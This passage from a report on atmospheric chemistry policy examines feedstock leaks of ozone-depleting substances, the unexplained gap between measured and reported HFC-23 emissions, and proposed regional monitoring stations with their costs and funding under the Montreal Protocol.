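The two estimates support each other, but the first is reliable only for gases with few other sources, unlike HCFC-22, which also leaks from hundreds of millions of air conditioners. The figure of 3.6 per cent is an average for modern plants, with a range of 1.5 to 6.1 per cent. For the 179,037 tonnes of CFCs that countries reported making in 2024, that range corresponds to 2.7 to 10.9 kt of lawful leakage. Several kilotonnes of illegal emissions could therefore be mistaken for ordinary feedstock losses.

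### From leaks to a delay in ozone recovery

To calculate the effect on the ozone layer, Reimann and colleagues projected feedstock production of each gas to 2100 and multiplied it by a leak rate. They added emissions from banks and other sources, then used each gas's lifetime to calculate future concentrations. They converted these into a single measure of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes. Scientists use the 1980 value of this measure, 1,071 ppt, as the benchmark for recovery.

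They compared three scenarios. In 2024 emissions were equivalent to 90 kt of CFC-11 in all three.

| Scenario | Leak rate | Emissions in 2050 (kt, CFC-11-equivalent) | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 3.6%, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 63 (55 to 75) | 2073 (2072 to 2077) |
| Low | 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Zero | 0% | 15 | 2065 |

The estimated delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11) is the difference between the first two scenarios. Carbon tetrachloride causes most of the delay because chemical plants use so much of it, it lasts for decades, and each tonne does slightly more damage than a tonne of CFC-11. Ozone-destroying chlorine should be declining slowly by the 2060s, so even differences in emissions that are modest compared with those of the 1980s can postpone recovery by years.

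The result depends heavily on how fast feedstock use grows. The team assumed that production of carbon tetrachloride would grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then level off. Production of HCFC-142b, which is used to make a plastic for car batteries, would grow by 6 per cent a year until 2034 and then by 4 per cent a year until 2050, more than tripling overall. Production of gases used only to make HFCs would decline. If production of all feedstocks instead kept growing until 2050 at the rates of the previous decade, the delay would be well over 10 years.

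The range of 6 to 11 years reflects these growth assumptions, with the main leak rates held fixed. It would be wider if it also covered leak rates from 1.5 to 6.1 per cent. The low scenario assumes that every plant cut its losses to 0.5 per cent in 2024. That didn't happen, so some of the delay is already unavoidable if the higher rates are right.

### Disputes over the leak rate

*Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), a reply published on the European fluorocarbon industry's website, points out that feedstock use weighted by damage to ozone was highest in 1993, because much of the later growth was in less harmful gases such as HCFC-22. This is a fair correction to the figure of 163 per cent, which is based on unweighted tonnes. It doesn't affect the projected delay, because Reimann and colleagues weighted each gas separately.

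The reply also says that emissions from feedstock use in the EU were only 0.03 per cent in 2024. If that is accurate, plants can emit much less than 3.6 per cent. But the figure comes from companies' own reports, and it seems to cover only the use of feedstock, whereas Reimann and colleagues expect most losses to occur during production. The reply also acknowledges that the EU accounts for less than 5 per cent of world feedstock production and use. Even if the EU leaked nothing, a leak rate of about 3.8 per cent elsewhere would bring the world average to 3.6 per cent.

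The reply's strongest objection concerns methyl chloroform. The scientific panel used this gas as a test case in 2022 because it was once a solvent and left almost no bank, so recent emissions should come from feedstock. Dividing emissions by production gave a leak rate of 2 per cent for 2019. But the reply cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that the ocean now releases methyl chloroform it absorbed decades ago. This could account for up to 30 per cent of the emissions calculated from air measurements. Removing the full 30 per cent would lower the leak rate to 1.4 per cent, which is still almost three times the rate that TEAP assumed in 1994.

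Halon-1301 is a fire suppressant that factories still make as feedstock for the insecticide fipronil. TEAP's fire-suppression committee uses a much higher emission rate for this production than Reimann and colleagues do. Slides from the Ozone Secretariat (2026) show that the committee's model matches measured emissions through 2024 if 26 per cent of feedstock production escapes. Reimann and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive and kept to 3.6 per cent. Old fire-fighting systems leaking faster than the model assumes could also explain the measured emissions. A tonne of halon-1301 does ten times as much damage to ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, so using 26 per cent would add another four years to the delay.

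The remedies are fairly ordinary, whichever rate is right. TEAP lists better plant design and maintenance, emissions monitoring, operator training and equipment to destroy unwanted by-products. It also recommends periodic mass balances, in which a plant compares the material it takes in with what it sells, stores and destroys. TEAP says regulation may be needed to make these measures worthwhile for companies.

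### The failed feedstock decision of 2025

At the parties' November 2025 meeting, some governments proposed a decision to collect more information on feedstock emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes four days of talks in which opponents objected to the extra reporting work, although it would have been voluntary. One delegate asked what the proposal was for, given that the treaty exempts feedstock. Others objected to assuming that feedstock had caused the rise in emissions, or to requesting data on emissions that fall under the UN climate convention.

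By Thursday, delegates had provisionally agreed to ask TEAP for an update in 2027, but only after deleting the paragraphs that invited countries to provide emissions data. They could not agree to request scenarios of the effect on the ozone layer, or information on halon-1301. On Friday, the proponents offered to replace the reference to halon-1301 with general wording about feedstocks with exceptionally high leak rates. Some parties now questioned whether a decision was needed at all, since the panels were already doing much of the work. The group closed without a compromise, so the request for an update was dropped too.

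The objection that feedstock had not been shown to cause the rise has some merit, given the unexplained carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-123. But plant data could help settle the question, so the objection is also a reason to collect them. The EU already requires companies that use ozone-depleting feedstocks to report their emissions for each substance, including losses in transport and storage.

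## Why measured HFC-23 emissions exceed reported ones

The Montreal Protocol leaves most feedstock leaks unregulated, but governments must report how much by-product HFC-23 escapes from each plant. For 2024 they reported about 1 kt, but atmospheric measurements imply emissions of about 14 kt. The best-supported explanation is that plants burned much less HFC-23 than they reported. However, scientists have located less than half of the excess.

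### How HFC-23 forms and how plants get rid of it

Plants make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces chlorine atoms with fluorine one at a time:

chloroform (CHCl₃) → HCFC-21 (CHCl₂F) → HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) → HFC-23 (CHF₃)

About 95 per cent of the world's by-product HFC-23 comes from HCFC-22 production. Operators draw off the HCFC-22 as it forms, but some of it always reacts again to form HFC-23. A plant typically generates 10 to 30 kg of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, and sometimes 40 kg, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Careful operation reduces this amount, although a company may earn more by making HCFC-22 faster and accepting more by-product.

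HFC-23 boils at −82 °C, far below the boiling point of HCFC-22, so a distillation column can separate the two. Some plants then store the HFC-23 under pressure, and others pipe it straight to an incinerator. Indian producers burn it at 1,100 °C for at least two seconds. The reported efficiency of the incinerator at a plant in Dordrecht, the Netherlands, is above 99.99 per cent. Plants can also sell the gas, mainly for fire suppression, very-low-temperature refrigeration and etching computer chips, or use it as feedstock for halon-1301.

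Most of the HFC-23 that escapes leaves through the plant's vents, for example when the incinerator breaks down. Smaller amounts leave in waste water, in the hydrochloric acid that the reaction also produces, and as an impurity in the HCFC-22. These amounts may reach the air days later and many kilometres away.

### How a plant calculates its emissions

Few plants measure everything that escapes. In China, which generates most of the world's HFC-23, a plant calculates how much it generated and subtracts what it burned, sold, converted into other chemicals or added to storage. The preferred method uses a daily gas sample from the production line:

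HFC-23 generated = HCFC-22 produced × (1 + correction for losses) × (HFC-23 ÷ HCFC-22 in the sample)

Suppose a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, corrects for losses of 1 per cent and finds 2 kg of HFC-23 per 100 kg of HCFC-22. It calculates that it generated 1,010 tonnes of HFC-23. If it burns 960 tonnes and sells 30, it reports emissions of 20 tonnes. The next table shows what its actual emissions would be if one of its figures were wrong.

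| Error | Generated (tonnes) | Burned or sold (tonnes) | Emitted (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 990 | 20 |
| The true ratio was 2.1%, not 2.0% | 1,061 | 990 | 71 |
| The true ratio was 2.5% | 1,263 | 990 | 273 |
| The incinerator's flow meter read 5% too high | 1,010 | 944 | 66 |
| The incinerator was off for a month, but the log shows it running | 1,010 | 910 | 100 |

A plant can instead calculate its HFC-23 by mass balance. It takes the chloroform it used, subtracts what went into HCFC-22 and HCFC-21 and what it lost, and assumes that the rest became HFC-23. This is much less precise. The example plant would use about 70,800 tonnes of chloroform, of which only 1,700 would end up as HFC-23, so an error of 1 per cent in the chloroform total would change the calculated HFC-23 by about 415 tonnes, or 40 per cent.

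The method India described to TEAP adds the HFC-23 sent for incineration to the closing stock and subtracts the opening stock. This gives the amount captured. If a plant also uses this figure as the amount generated, its calculated emissions will always be zero, because the figure omits gas that leaked before reaching the meter. India has reported zero HFC-23 emissions every year since 2021. Its producers say that the gas stays in a closed system from reactor to incinerator and that they check for leaks.

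TEAP gives two other ways an operator could honestly report too little. An environmental permit may require monitoring only at vents that carry little HFC-23. Or the operator may test the main vent four times a year, but happen to test only when the gas is going to the incinerator.

### The three totals

Governments reported that their plants generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and emitted 1,003 tonnes, so about 96 per cent was apparently destroyed, used or stored. China's 23 plants accounted for 938 tonnes of the emissions and ten American plants for 57. The European Union reported 1.5 tonnes from four plants and Mexico less than a kilogram from one. TEAP could not fully explain why emissions per plant varied so much.

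TEAP then added estimates for other known sources. Plants may already have reported some of the HFC-23 in their acid and waste water, so TEAP may have counted it twice.

| Source | Emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| HCFC and HFC plants, as reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Turning HCFC-22 into the ingredients of fluoropolymers | 100 to 1,000 |
| Acid, waste water and products from HCFC-22 plants | 10 to 1,000 |
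| Electrochemical fluorination, another way of making fluorinated chemicals | 10 to 100 |
| Fire protection, refrigeration and electronics | 280 to 300 |
| Other chemical plants, feedstock use and impurities in old refrigerant | 123 |
| Total | about 1,500 to 3,500 |

The third total is based on atmospheric measurements. The SAP's latest estimate, from its 2026 assessment, is 14 ± 1 kt a year for 2022 to 2024, down from a peak of 17 ± 1 kt in 2018 and 2019. Subtracting TEAP's total leaves 10.5 to 12.5 kt a year unexplained. The two panels presented an update on the gap to the parties in Kigali in November 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

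The discrepancy matters for judging whether plants destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", as the treaty requires. In projects that the Multilateral Fund supports, this phrase means emitting no more than 0.1 per cent of the mass of the intended product, and the United States applies the same limit to its plants. Reported emissions for 2023 were about 0.08 per cent of the world's HCFC-22 production, while measured emissions were a little over 1 per cent.

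### Twenty years of agreement, then a gap

Reported and measured HFC-23 emissions used to match. Montzka and colleagues found in their 2025 report to the parties that the two differed by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 kt a year between 1995 and 2014.

Between 2003 and 2014, under the UN climate convention's Clean Development Mechanism, industrialised countries paid HCFC-22 plants in developing countries to install equipment for destroying HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning it was a cheap way to earn carbon credits. The scheme also required the destruction to be verified. In 2010 and 2011 the plants reported destroying almost 10 kt a year, mostly in China, and the atmospheric estimates were consistent with this. Because the destruction was verified, this agreement is good evidence that atmospheric measurements can detect the effect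 when plants burn the gas.

After the payments ended, governments introduced their own programmes. China reported destroying or otherwise preventing 45 per cent of the HFC-23 emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016, 98 per cent in 2017 and 99.8 per cent in 2018 (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*). India ordered its plants to destroy all their HFC-23 from 2016. These measures should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, according to calculations in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). Emissions instead rose, reaching 15.9 ± 0.9 kt in 2018, the highest level on record at the time.

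The gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 kt within five years, then narrowed to between 11.4 and 12.8 kt in 2023. It grew mainly because reported emissions fell sharply; measured emissions were only about 4 kt higher in 2023 than in 2014.

### Where the excess comes from

The clearest regional evidence comes from the Gosan station in South Korea. Adam and colleagues used its readings to estimate emissions of 5.6 ± 0.7 kt from eastern China in 2023, when China reported 0.9 kt for the whole country. The difference of 4.7 ± 0.7 kt is about 40 per cent of the global gap. Measurements in Guangzhou, in southern China, gave a separate estimate of 6.7 ± 3.1 kt a year for 2021–2022, which is consistent but much less precise.

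Eastern China's HFC-23 emissions have fallen from about 8 kt in 2019. Montzka and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the global decline since then to this fall, although Adam and colleagues give an uncertainty of more than 50 percentage points for a similar figure. The fall has stalled, with yearly estimates of 4.6, 4.9 and 5.6 kt from 2021 to 2023.

Elsewhere, the differences are small in tonnes. Seven countries in north-western Europe together emitted about 0.15 kt in 2023, compared with 0.02 kt in their latest reports to the climate convention. Australia emitted less than it reported. South Korea emitted 0.23 kt and reported zero from its one plant, but most of the 0.23 kt probably came from other sources. The country reported to the climate convention that fire protection, refrigeration and electronics released about 0.18 kt in 2022.

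The regional estimates for 2023 add up to 6.1 ± 0.7 kt, which leaves about 8 kt of emissions with no known location. Producing countries that no station covers well enough account for only 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that governments reported generating, or about 1.7 kt, so most of the 8 kt would remain unexplained even if their plants had vented all of it. Either those countries generate much more than they report, or a lot comes from parts of China that Gosan does not detect, or there is another source. China reported generating 19.2 kt in 2023, so its plants had enough gas to account for several more kilotonnes.

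### Testing the explanations

Errors in the atmospheric estimates are too small to explain a gap of this size, since satellite measurements confirm the trend and the gas's long lifetime barely affects the result. Any other explanation has to account for about 10 kt of emissions a year and for the gap's sudden start in 2015.

| Explanation | Amount it could add (kt a year) | Would it start suddenly in 2015? |
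|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 forms in the air from other gases | Less than 0.2 | No |
| More escapes from fire protection, refrigeration and electronics than TEAP assumes | Up to about 2 | No |
| Plants overlook minor leaks and waste streams | Up to about 1, mostly in TEAP's total already | No |
| An unidentified process emits HFC-23 | Unknown | Only by coincidence |
| Plants burn less than they report | More than 10 | Yes |

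Formation in the air is the easiest explanation to rule out. Some refrigerants and foam-blowing gases, such as HFC-143a and HFO-1234ze, break down into trifluoroacetaldehyde, and sunlight can turn a little of that into HFC-23. In 2024 the SAP could only set an upper limit of 0.43 kt a year on this source. Two laboratory teams then measured the yield by different methods, and both found that sunlight of a typical wavelength converted 0.17 per cent of the molecules. The upper limit is now 0.215 kt a year, and the true figure is probably lower.

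Deliberate uses of HFC-23 are also too small to explain the gap. Reported consumption was about 2.2 kt in 2024, and TEAP estimates that roughly 0.3 kt a year escapes from these uses. Even if all 2.2 kt had escaped immediately, it would account for less than a fifth of the gap.

Poor measurement at plants is a more plausible explanation, but overlooked side streams release too little gas to account for the gap. TEAP calculated that if the acid from every HCFC-22 plant contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23 and went untreated, about 0.7 kt a year would escape. Occasional incinerator breakdowns would not be enough either. If other known sources emit 0.5 to 2.5 kt a year, the HCFC-22 plants must emit 11.5 to 13.5 kt, roughly half of the gas they reported generating. Breakdowns alone could explain that only if the average incinerator were down for half the year, and a competent operator would notice such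 a long outage.

Plants could also be generating more HFC-23 than they calculate. TEAP's best estimate of world generation is about 25 kt a year, close to the reported total, but its range extends to 32 kt. The extra 8 kt or so, if vented, would account for most of the gap. But a large error in the assumed generation rates should also have produced a gap before the carbon-credit scheme, when plants in developing countries vented most of what they generated, and it did not. Actual generation rates would have to have risen sharply after 2014 without anyone recording it.

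The leading candidate for an underestimated source is the conversion of HCFC-22 into tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene, which are used to make fluoropolymers such as Teflon. Few plants have published how much HFC-23 this step produces. TEAP assumes about 1 kg per tonne of HCFC-22, and plants use around 960,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 this way each year. The rate would have to be more than ten times higher to account for the gap. Adam and colleagues do not rule this out, but fluoropolymer production has grown over many years rather than starting suddenly in 2015. TEAP looked for new sources, process changes or rapid growth in existing uses since 2015 and found nothing large enough.

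A new source of HFC-23 could explain the gap between measured and reported emissions only through an unlikely coincidence. Reported destruction in a few developing countries increased by more than 15 kt a year over the period in which the gap opened. If all of that destruction was real, an unrelated process must have started releasing about the same amount of HFC-23 in the same few years. The gap could be explained without this coincidence if much of the reported destruction did not happen.

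The end of the carbon credits could explain why plants stopped burning the gas. Destroying HFC-23 costs money and produces little of value, so a plant without credits to sell would save money by turning off its incinerator. That would explain higher emissions, but measured emissions would exceed reported ones only if the plants, or the officials compiling their figures, also reported destruction that did not take place. No published evidence from inside a plant shows that anyone did so.

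Some of the reported destruction was real. Plants reported generating more than 24 kt of HFC-23 in 2023, and only about 14 kt from all sources reached the air, so at least 10 kt must have been burned, used or stored. From 2015 to 2019, the gap between measured and reported emissions was about 4 kt a year smaller than the destruction that developing countries reported. Adam and colleagues conclude that governments have continued to under-report emissions from HCFC-22 production, though they acknowledge that other sources could contribute. TEAP only questions whether the reported data are complete, but its terms of reference bar it from judging national plans or regulations.

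### China's account

China's submissions to the Ozone Secretariat describe a system that ought to catch large-scale venting. A September 2021 notice from its environment ministry requires plants to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, keep records of the gas they generate, burn, store and sell, and prevent direct emissions when an incinerator is shut down. Every year since 2021, the ministry has sent technical experts to all HCFC-22 producers to check the metering and incinerators, and financial experts to check sales and stocks. Their findings become the figures that China reports under the treaty.

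Reported emissions rose from 48 tonnes for 2020 to 1,090 tonnes for 2021, the year the inspections began. The inspectors may have found emissions that companies had left out. The 2020 figure may also cover only part of the industry, because China was not yet bound by the Kigali Amendment. Even if the inspections improved the figures, most of the difference between measured and reported emissions remained unexplained.

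The submissions also show weaknesses in how emissions were calculated. China had no standard method for calculating HFC-23 emissions until March 2026, so the experts chose a method for each plant and adjusted the result using their own experience. Some companies did not take daily samples because the gas at the sampling point contains hydrofluoric acid, which is dangerous to handle. For those plants the experts used the chloroform balance, the method most sensitive to small errors.

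The new standard specifies where and how to sample, what to include and how to check the data. In February 2026 the ministry trained more than 120 company staff and local officials to apply it, partly at a working plant in Shandong. Figures for 2026, the first year mostly covered by the standard, are due in September 2027. If poor measurement at the plants caused the gap, China's reported emissions should then rise by several kilotonnes.

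### Measuring one factory from outside

Researchers can check a plant's reported emissions by measuring its plume and comparing it with a known release of another gas. *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions*, by Rust, Vollmer and colleagues, describes such a test at a Dutch fluorochemical factory, apparently the Dordrecht plant, between 17 June and 7 August 2022. With the company's cooperation, the team released a harmless gas, HFC-161, next to the factory at measured rates and sampled the air about 22 km away, near the top of a 213-metre tower at Cabauw.

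HFC-161 does not otherwise occur in the atmosphere, so all of it at the tower must have come from the experiment, and the researchers could calculate the factory's emissions from the ratio of the two gases. For example, if they released 1 kg of HFC-161 an hour and the tower recorded an excess of 10 ppt of HFC-161 and 5 ppt of HFC-23, the factory was emitting about 0.7 kg of HFC-23 an hour. The answer is more than 0.5 kg because HFC-23 molecules are almost one and a half times as heavy as HFC-161 molecules. The result includes emissions from leaks and vents that the operator does not monitor.

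The factory emitted more HFC-23 than it had reported, but its incinerator was destroying the gas effectively, according to *Chemical industry failing to stop emissions of super-strong greenhouse gas HFC-23*, a University of Bristol article by three of the researchers. They estimate that global emissions would fall by at least 85 per cent if every factory destroyed the gas as effectively. Cutting 14 kt by 85 per cent would leave about 2 kt, which is within TEAP's range for known sources.

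The 85 per cent figure is extrapolated from seven weeks at one factory. Its managers knew about the experiment and had an incentive to run the incinerator carefully. HFC-23 emissions from Dordrecht also vary a lot over time, so a few weeks may not represent the year. According to the company, concentrated HFC-23 escaped in 2022 only when equipment failed or during start-ups and shutdowns. The company added a second treatment system at the end of 2023 to deal with those releases.

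Even so, the experiment shows that a working plant can come close to the low emissions governments report, which weakens the argument that the technology causes the gap. It also shows that an outside team can check a factory's figures without relying on its meters or logbooks. The same method would work at a plant in Shandong, but the researchers would need permission to release the tracer next to it.

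## Regions without monitoring and plans to cover them

Many industrial regions have no monitoring station close enough to detect their emissions. All the regional estimates of HFC-23 emissions for 2023 added up to 43 ± 10 per cent of the global total, according to Montzka and colleagues.

### What the stations cover

The next table divides each regional estimate for 2023 by the global total of 14.2 kt.

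| Area | Station | Share of global HFC-23 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | Gosan | 39% |
| South Korea, North Korea and western Japan | Gosan | 2.4% |
| North-western Europe | Several | 1.1% |
| Australia | Cape Grim | 0.2% |
| Everywhere else | No estimate | 57% |

Scientists used measurements from the Gosan station to estimate 97 per cent of the emissions they could assign to a region. Without Gosan, the estimates in the table would have covered about 1 per cent of the global total.

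Coverage is incomplete even in eastern Asia. Nobody knows what share of China's HFC-23 emissions affects the readings at Gosan. Researchers have made separate estimates for northern China from the Shangdianzi station, but these can't simply be added to the Gosan figures to get a national total. In Japan, Gosan covers the west, which has only some of the country's HCFC-22 plants.

Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States all reported generating HFC-23 in 2023, but no atmospheric estimate covers any of them after 2019. Together they reported emissions of about 0.05 kt a year to the Ozone Secretariat for 2022 and 2023. The United States and Russia alone reported about 1 kt for 2022 to the UN climate convention, whose figures cover all uses of the gas. Both figures are small compared with the global gap of more than 11 kt, but no station is positioned to confirm either of them or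 India's report of zero emissions.

Coverage also depends on the gas. For example, scientists have used measurements over the United States to estimate the country's emissions of CFC-11 and HCFC-124, but not its recent emissions of HFC-23.

For controlled gases in general, the gaps extend well beyond five countries. *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky*, an article by the American environmental group NRDC, quotes a 2020 list from the Ozone Research Managers, who advise governments on ozone research. They found little or no coverage of South America, most of Africa, eastern Europe, much of South-East Asia, or western, southern and central Asia. Their list also included Australia, New Zealand and parts of North America. An inversion for most of these places would largely repeat the inventory figures it started from.

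### Ten proposed locations

An expert committee has proposed ten locations for new monitoring stations and given priority to five regions, which are listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026). The committee advises the trust fund that pays for research under the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement from which the Montreal Protocol grew.

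| Priority region | Possible host | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Asia | India or Bangladesh | Informal talks with India |
| South-East Asia | Viet Nam | Viet Nam interested |
| Southern Africa | Botswana or South Africa | South Africa interested |
| Middle East | Saudi Arabia | Informal talks with Saudi Arabia |
| Central and southern South America | Brazil or Argentina | Brazil interested |

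The other five locations are in Algeria, Ecuador, Mexico, Nigeria and Russia, and the committee has not yet ranked them.

The priority regions only partly match the gaps in HFC-23 coverage. They include India and Argentina, but not Mexico, Russia, the United States, or inland China, where some of the missing HFC-23 may come from. The committee chose these regions based on consumption of several groups of gases and on where it expects large emissions in future, so the new stations may be more useful for tracking refrigerants than for explaining the missing HFC-23.

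### How scientists choose a site

Choosing station sites starts with a map of likely emissions and records of the prevailing winds. The committee's scientists drew circles of 500 and 1,000 km around each candidate site to show roughly which areas a station there could sample. They used winds 50 metres above the ground.

They then tested the ten locations with an observing system simulation experiment, in which scientists invent a set of emissions and use a weather model to calculate what a station would record. The scientists can then check how well they could infer the emissions from those readings. If the final site is far from the tested location or has different terrain, they have to repeat the simulation.

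Seasonal winds can affect which emissions a station detects as much as its distance from the sources does. At a candidate location in Viet Nam, the wind brings air from different regions at different times of year. A station there could cover more territory than one with steady winds, but it might miss emissions from a particular factory for months.

After the simulations, someone has to collect real air. The committee's plan has three stages:

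1. Local staff fill flasks twice a week for about six months, to find out whether the site and the people running it are suitable. If not, the scientists try another site.
2. If the site is suitable, the staff fill flasks more often, for up to two years.
3. The station then switches to on-site instruments or to daily flasks for the long term.

Many of the obstacles are practical. A site needs reliable electricity, air conditioning, an internet connection, roads and security. It also needs a tower at least 30 metres high, because air near the ground contains too much local pollution. The secretariat has been looking at existing weather stations, telephone masts and sites that monitor for nuclear tests, which might already meet some of these needs.

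A pilot station on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, funded by the European Union, showed that this work can be slow. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, a set of slides from November 2025, customs and transport problems can delay the data. Instrument faults took time to find and fix because the laboratory was far from the island. Hydrocarbons from local sources interfered with readings of some gases, though a taller tower might have reduced the interference. The scientists concluded that they needed two years of measurements to trust the results. They also considered a willing local partner essential, and they had one at the University of Dhaka.

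To be useful, a station must also share its data so that several groups can examine the readings, and it must use the same calibration scales as AGAGE or NOAA.

### Flasks or a full station

The table below compares the two kinds of station using the secretariat's estimates for the first five years. The number of readings is based on an assumed 600 a month from on-site instruments and one flask a day.

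| | On-site instruments | Daily flasks, filled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Total for five years | $1.08–2.44 million | $0.55–1.43 million |
| Preparation and years 1–2 (flasks in both cases) | $0.26–0.89 million | $0.26–0.89 million |
| Years 3–5 | $0.82–1.54 million | $0.29–0.54 million |
| Running cost in each of years 4 and 5 | $114,000–287,000 | $92,500–168,600 |
| Readings in years 3–5 | about 21,600 | about 1,100 |
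| Cost per reading in years 3–5 | about $40–70 | about $260–490 |

On-site instruments cost much more to install but, at the low end of the estimates, only about $21,500 a year more to run, and they produce about 20 times as many readings. A full station would be the obvious choice if cost per reading were the only concern.

However, each extra reading adds less as the number of readings grows. Alistair Manning and Luke Western took frequent measurements and discarded most of them to imitate flasks filled daily, every other day or weekly. They calculated emissions of HFC-134a in East Asia from each set. Daily and every-other-day samples gave emissions and trends close to those from the full data. More frequent sampling made the trends less uncertain and the source locations more precise. Results for CFC-11 were similar.

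Daily flasks therefore look like good value for estimating a country's total emissions of a common refrigerant. They may work less well for HFC-23, which comes from a few plants and can escape in bursts. In its slides, the secretariat also recommends daily sampling for two years based on this study, but the cost estimates are based on a flask every other day during that period.

Laboratory capacity also limits flask sampling. In slides from November 2025, the secretariat put worldwide spare capacity at about 2,000 samples a year. Six stations each filling one flask a day would produce 2,190. By July 2026, more laboratories in the United States, Europe and China were becoming available.

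Using a site that already has a tower, a building and power would cut the low cost estimate by 22 per cent for on-site instruments and by 58 per cent for daily flasks with automatic sampling. The saving is larger for flasks because the tower and building make up more of the total cost.

The secretariat estimates that ten new stations, four with on-site instruments and six that take daily flask samples, would cost $10.4 million to $25.1 million over five years, including management and contingencies. Even the higher figure is less than 4 per cent of the $695 million that the parties put into the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. The parties can therefore afford the first five years, but stations become more useful the longer they run, and someone will have to fund them after that.

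### From a white paper to pilot projects

After the discovery of unexpected CFC-11 emissions, the Scientific Assessment Panel wrote a white paper on the gaps in regional monitoring and a plan to close them. The parties responded in 2021 by asking for monitoring options, suitable locations and costs in time for a meeting in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIII/4*. Later in 2023, they asked for better cost estimates, a list of possible stations and ways to pay for them in the long term, according to the Ozone Secretariat's slides, *Enhancing the global and regional atmospheric monitoring of substances*.

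The parties first set aside money for evaluating sites in 2024. In *Decision XXXVI/1*, they allowed the Ozone Secretariat to spend $400,000 on this, but stressed the importance of consulting a government before taking even exploratory measurements on its territory. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for a few pilot projects.

In November 2025, the EU proposed that the secretariat continue evaluating sites and look for existing stations near the ten locations. Delegates could not agree on how to describe the role of "interested Parties", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They also disagreed about whether to describe the secretariat's money as temporary until other funds arrived, because some delegates expected the EU to pay. They removed that wording and, when time ran out on Friday evening, deleted the entire preamble.

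The final text of *Decision XXXVII/1* gave the Ozone Secretariat $100,000 for 2026, a quarter of the 2025 amount, and made the work depend on the "voluntary participation" of the countries concerned.

In June 2026, the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee provided much more money, setting aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). That is about $3.1 million per project, which is more than the secretariat's highest estimate for one station but also covers training. The committee added $1.8 million to keep three other stations running once the Vienna Convention's trust fund has set them up.

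To receive the money, a government must promise in writing to make the station's data openly available. It receives each later payment only if the station has released its data and the government has spent more than 20 per cent of the previous payment. Under the draft agreement, the country must return equipment bought by the Fund if the station stops operating or stops releasing data, or if the Executive Committee asks for it. The Fund will cover running costs for up to five years at first, and the committee will review the options for later support.

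These projects will take years to produce results. Countries have to submit their requests for preparation money to the committee's 102nd meeting, which would fall in mid-2028 if the 100th takes place in June 2027 as scheduled and the committee keeps to its usual two meetings a year. Six months of test flasks and up to two years of more frequent sampling would follow, so any on-site instruments might not start until about 2031. The flasks could provide useful estimates sooner. Stations funded by other organisations could also be faster, and Georgetown University plans flask sampling at seven sites.

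### What supporters and possible hosts want

Delegates discussed the plans in Bangkok in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The EU, the most direct supporter, was still trying to release €4.5 million and hoped for approval that year to establish at least three stations. Canada welcomed the plans but asked what would happen to the gaps that would remain. The United States wanted the EU and the Multilateral Fund to coordinate their spending.

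Some developing countries asked for more monitoring than the committee had proposed. Mexico asked whether the plan would go beyond the five priority regions and offered the use of its existing infrastructure. Kenya wanted upgrades to existing sites, including one in East Africa. Brazil repeated its offer to host a station but wanted reliable long-term funding.

India and Saudi Arabia were more cautious, saying that hosting was entirely voluntary and that a station must not become a means of policing or enforcement. Their concern is understandable, because a government that hosts a station agrees to publish evidence about its own industry. But once the data are public, anyone can compare them with what the country reported, whether or not the parties call the station a policing tool.

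Iran asked whether a station would also need the consent of neighbouring countries within its range. Such a rule would let a government block measurements that would reveal its emissions. South Korea's station at Gosan has been useful largely because it samples air from China, and a rule requiring neighbours' consent could have prevented it from doing so.

China asked for a smooth process with stable, predictable funding. According to the advisory committee, China is also building a large monitoring station and a calibration facility of its own. If China shares the data, the station and facility could help fill the gap left by Gosan. Outside scientists would still want to compare the readings with those from other networks.

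The parties discussed the plans again in Kigali in November 2026. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they considered how to govern and finance the stations, share the data and deal with liability. They could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

This did not cancel the money the Executive Committee had set aside in June, and the committee's guidelines already answer some questions about data and equipment. But it left possible hosts without a common set of rules. Each may have to settle the remaining terms separately, and a country wary of publishing its data can decline to apply.

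The new stations will also compete with other needs for the Multilateral Fund's money. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that the Fund would require at least $1,282 million for 2027 to 2029, including regional monitoring, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). The parties agreed to little more than half of that. The $11.05 million for monitoring is a small part of the total, but countries also want the Fund to pay for replacing refrigerants and training technicians, which they must do to meet their legal limits.

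### Risks to the existing networks

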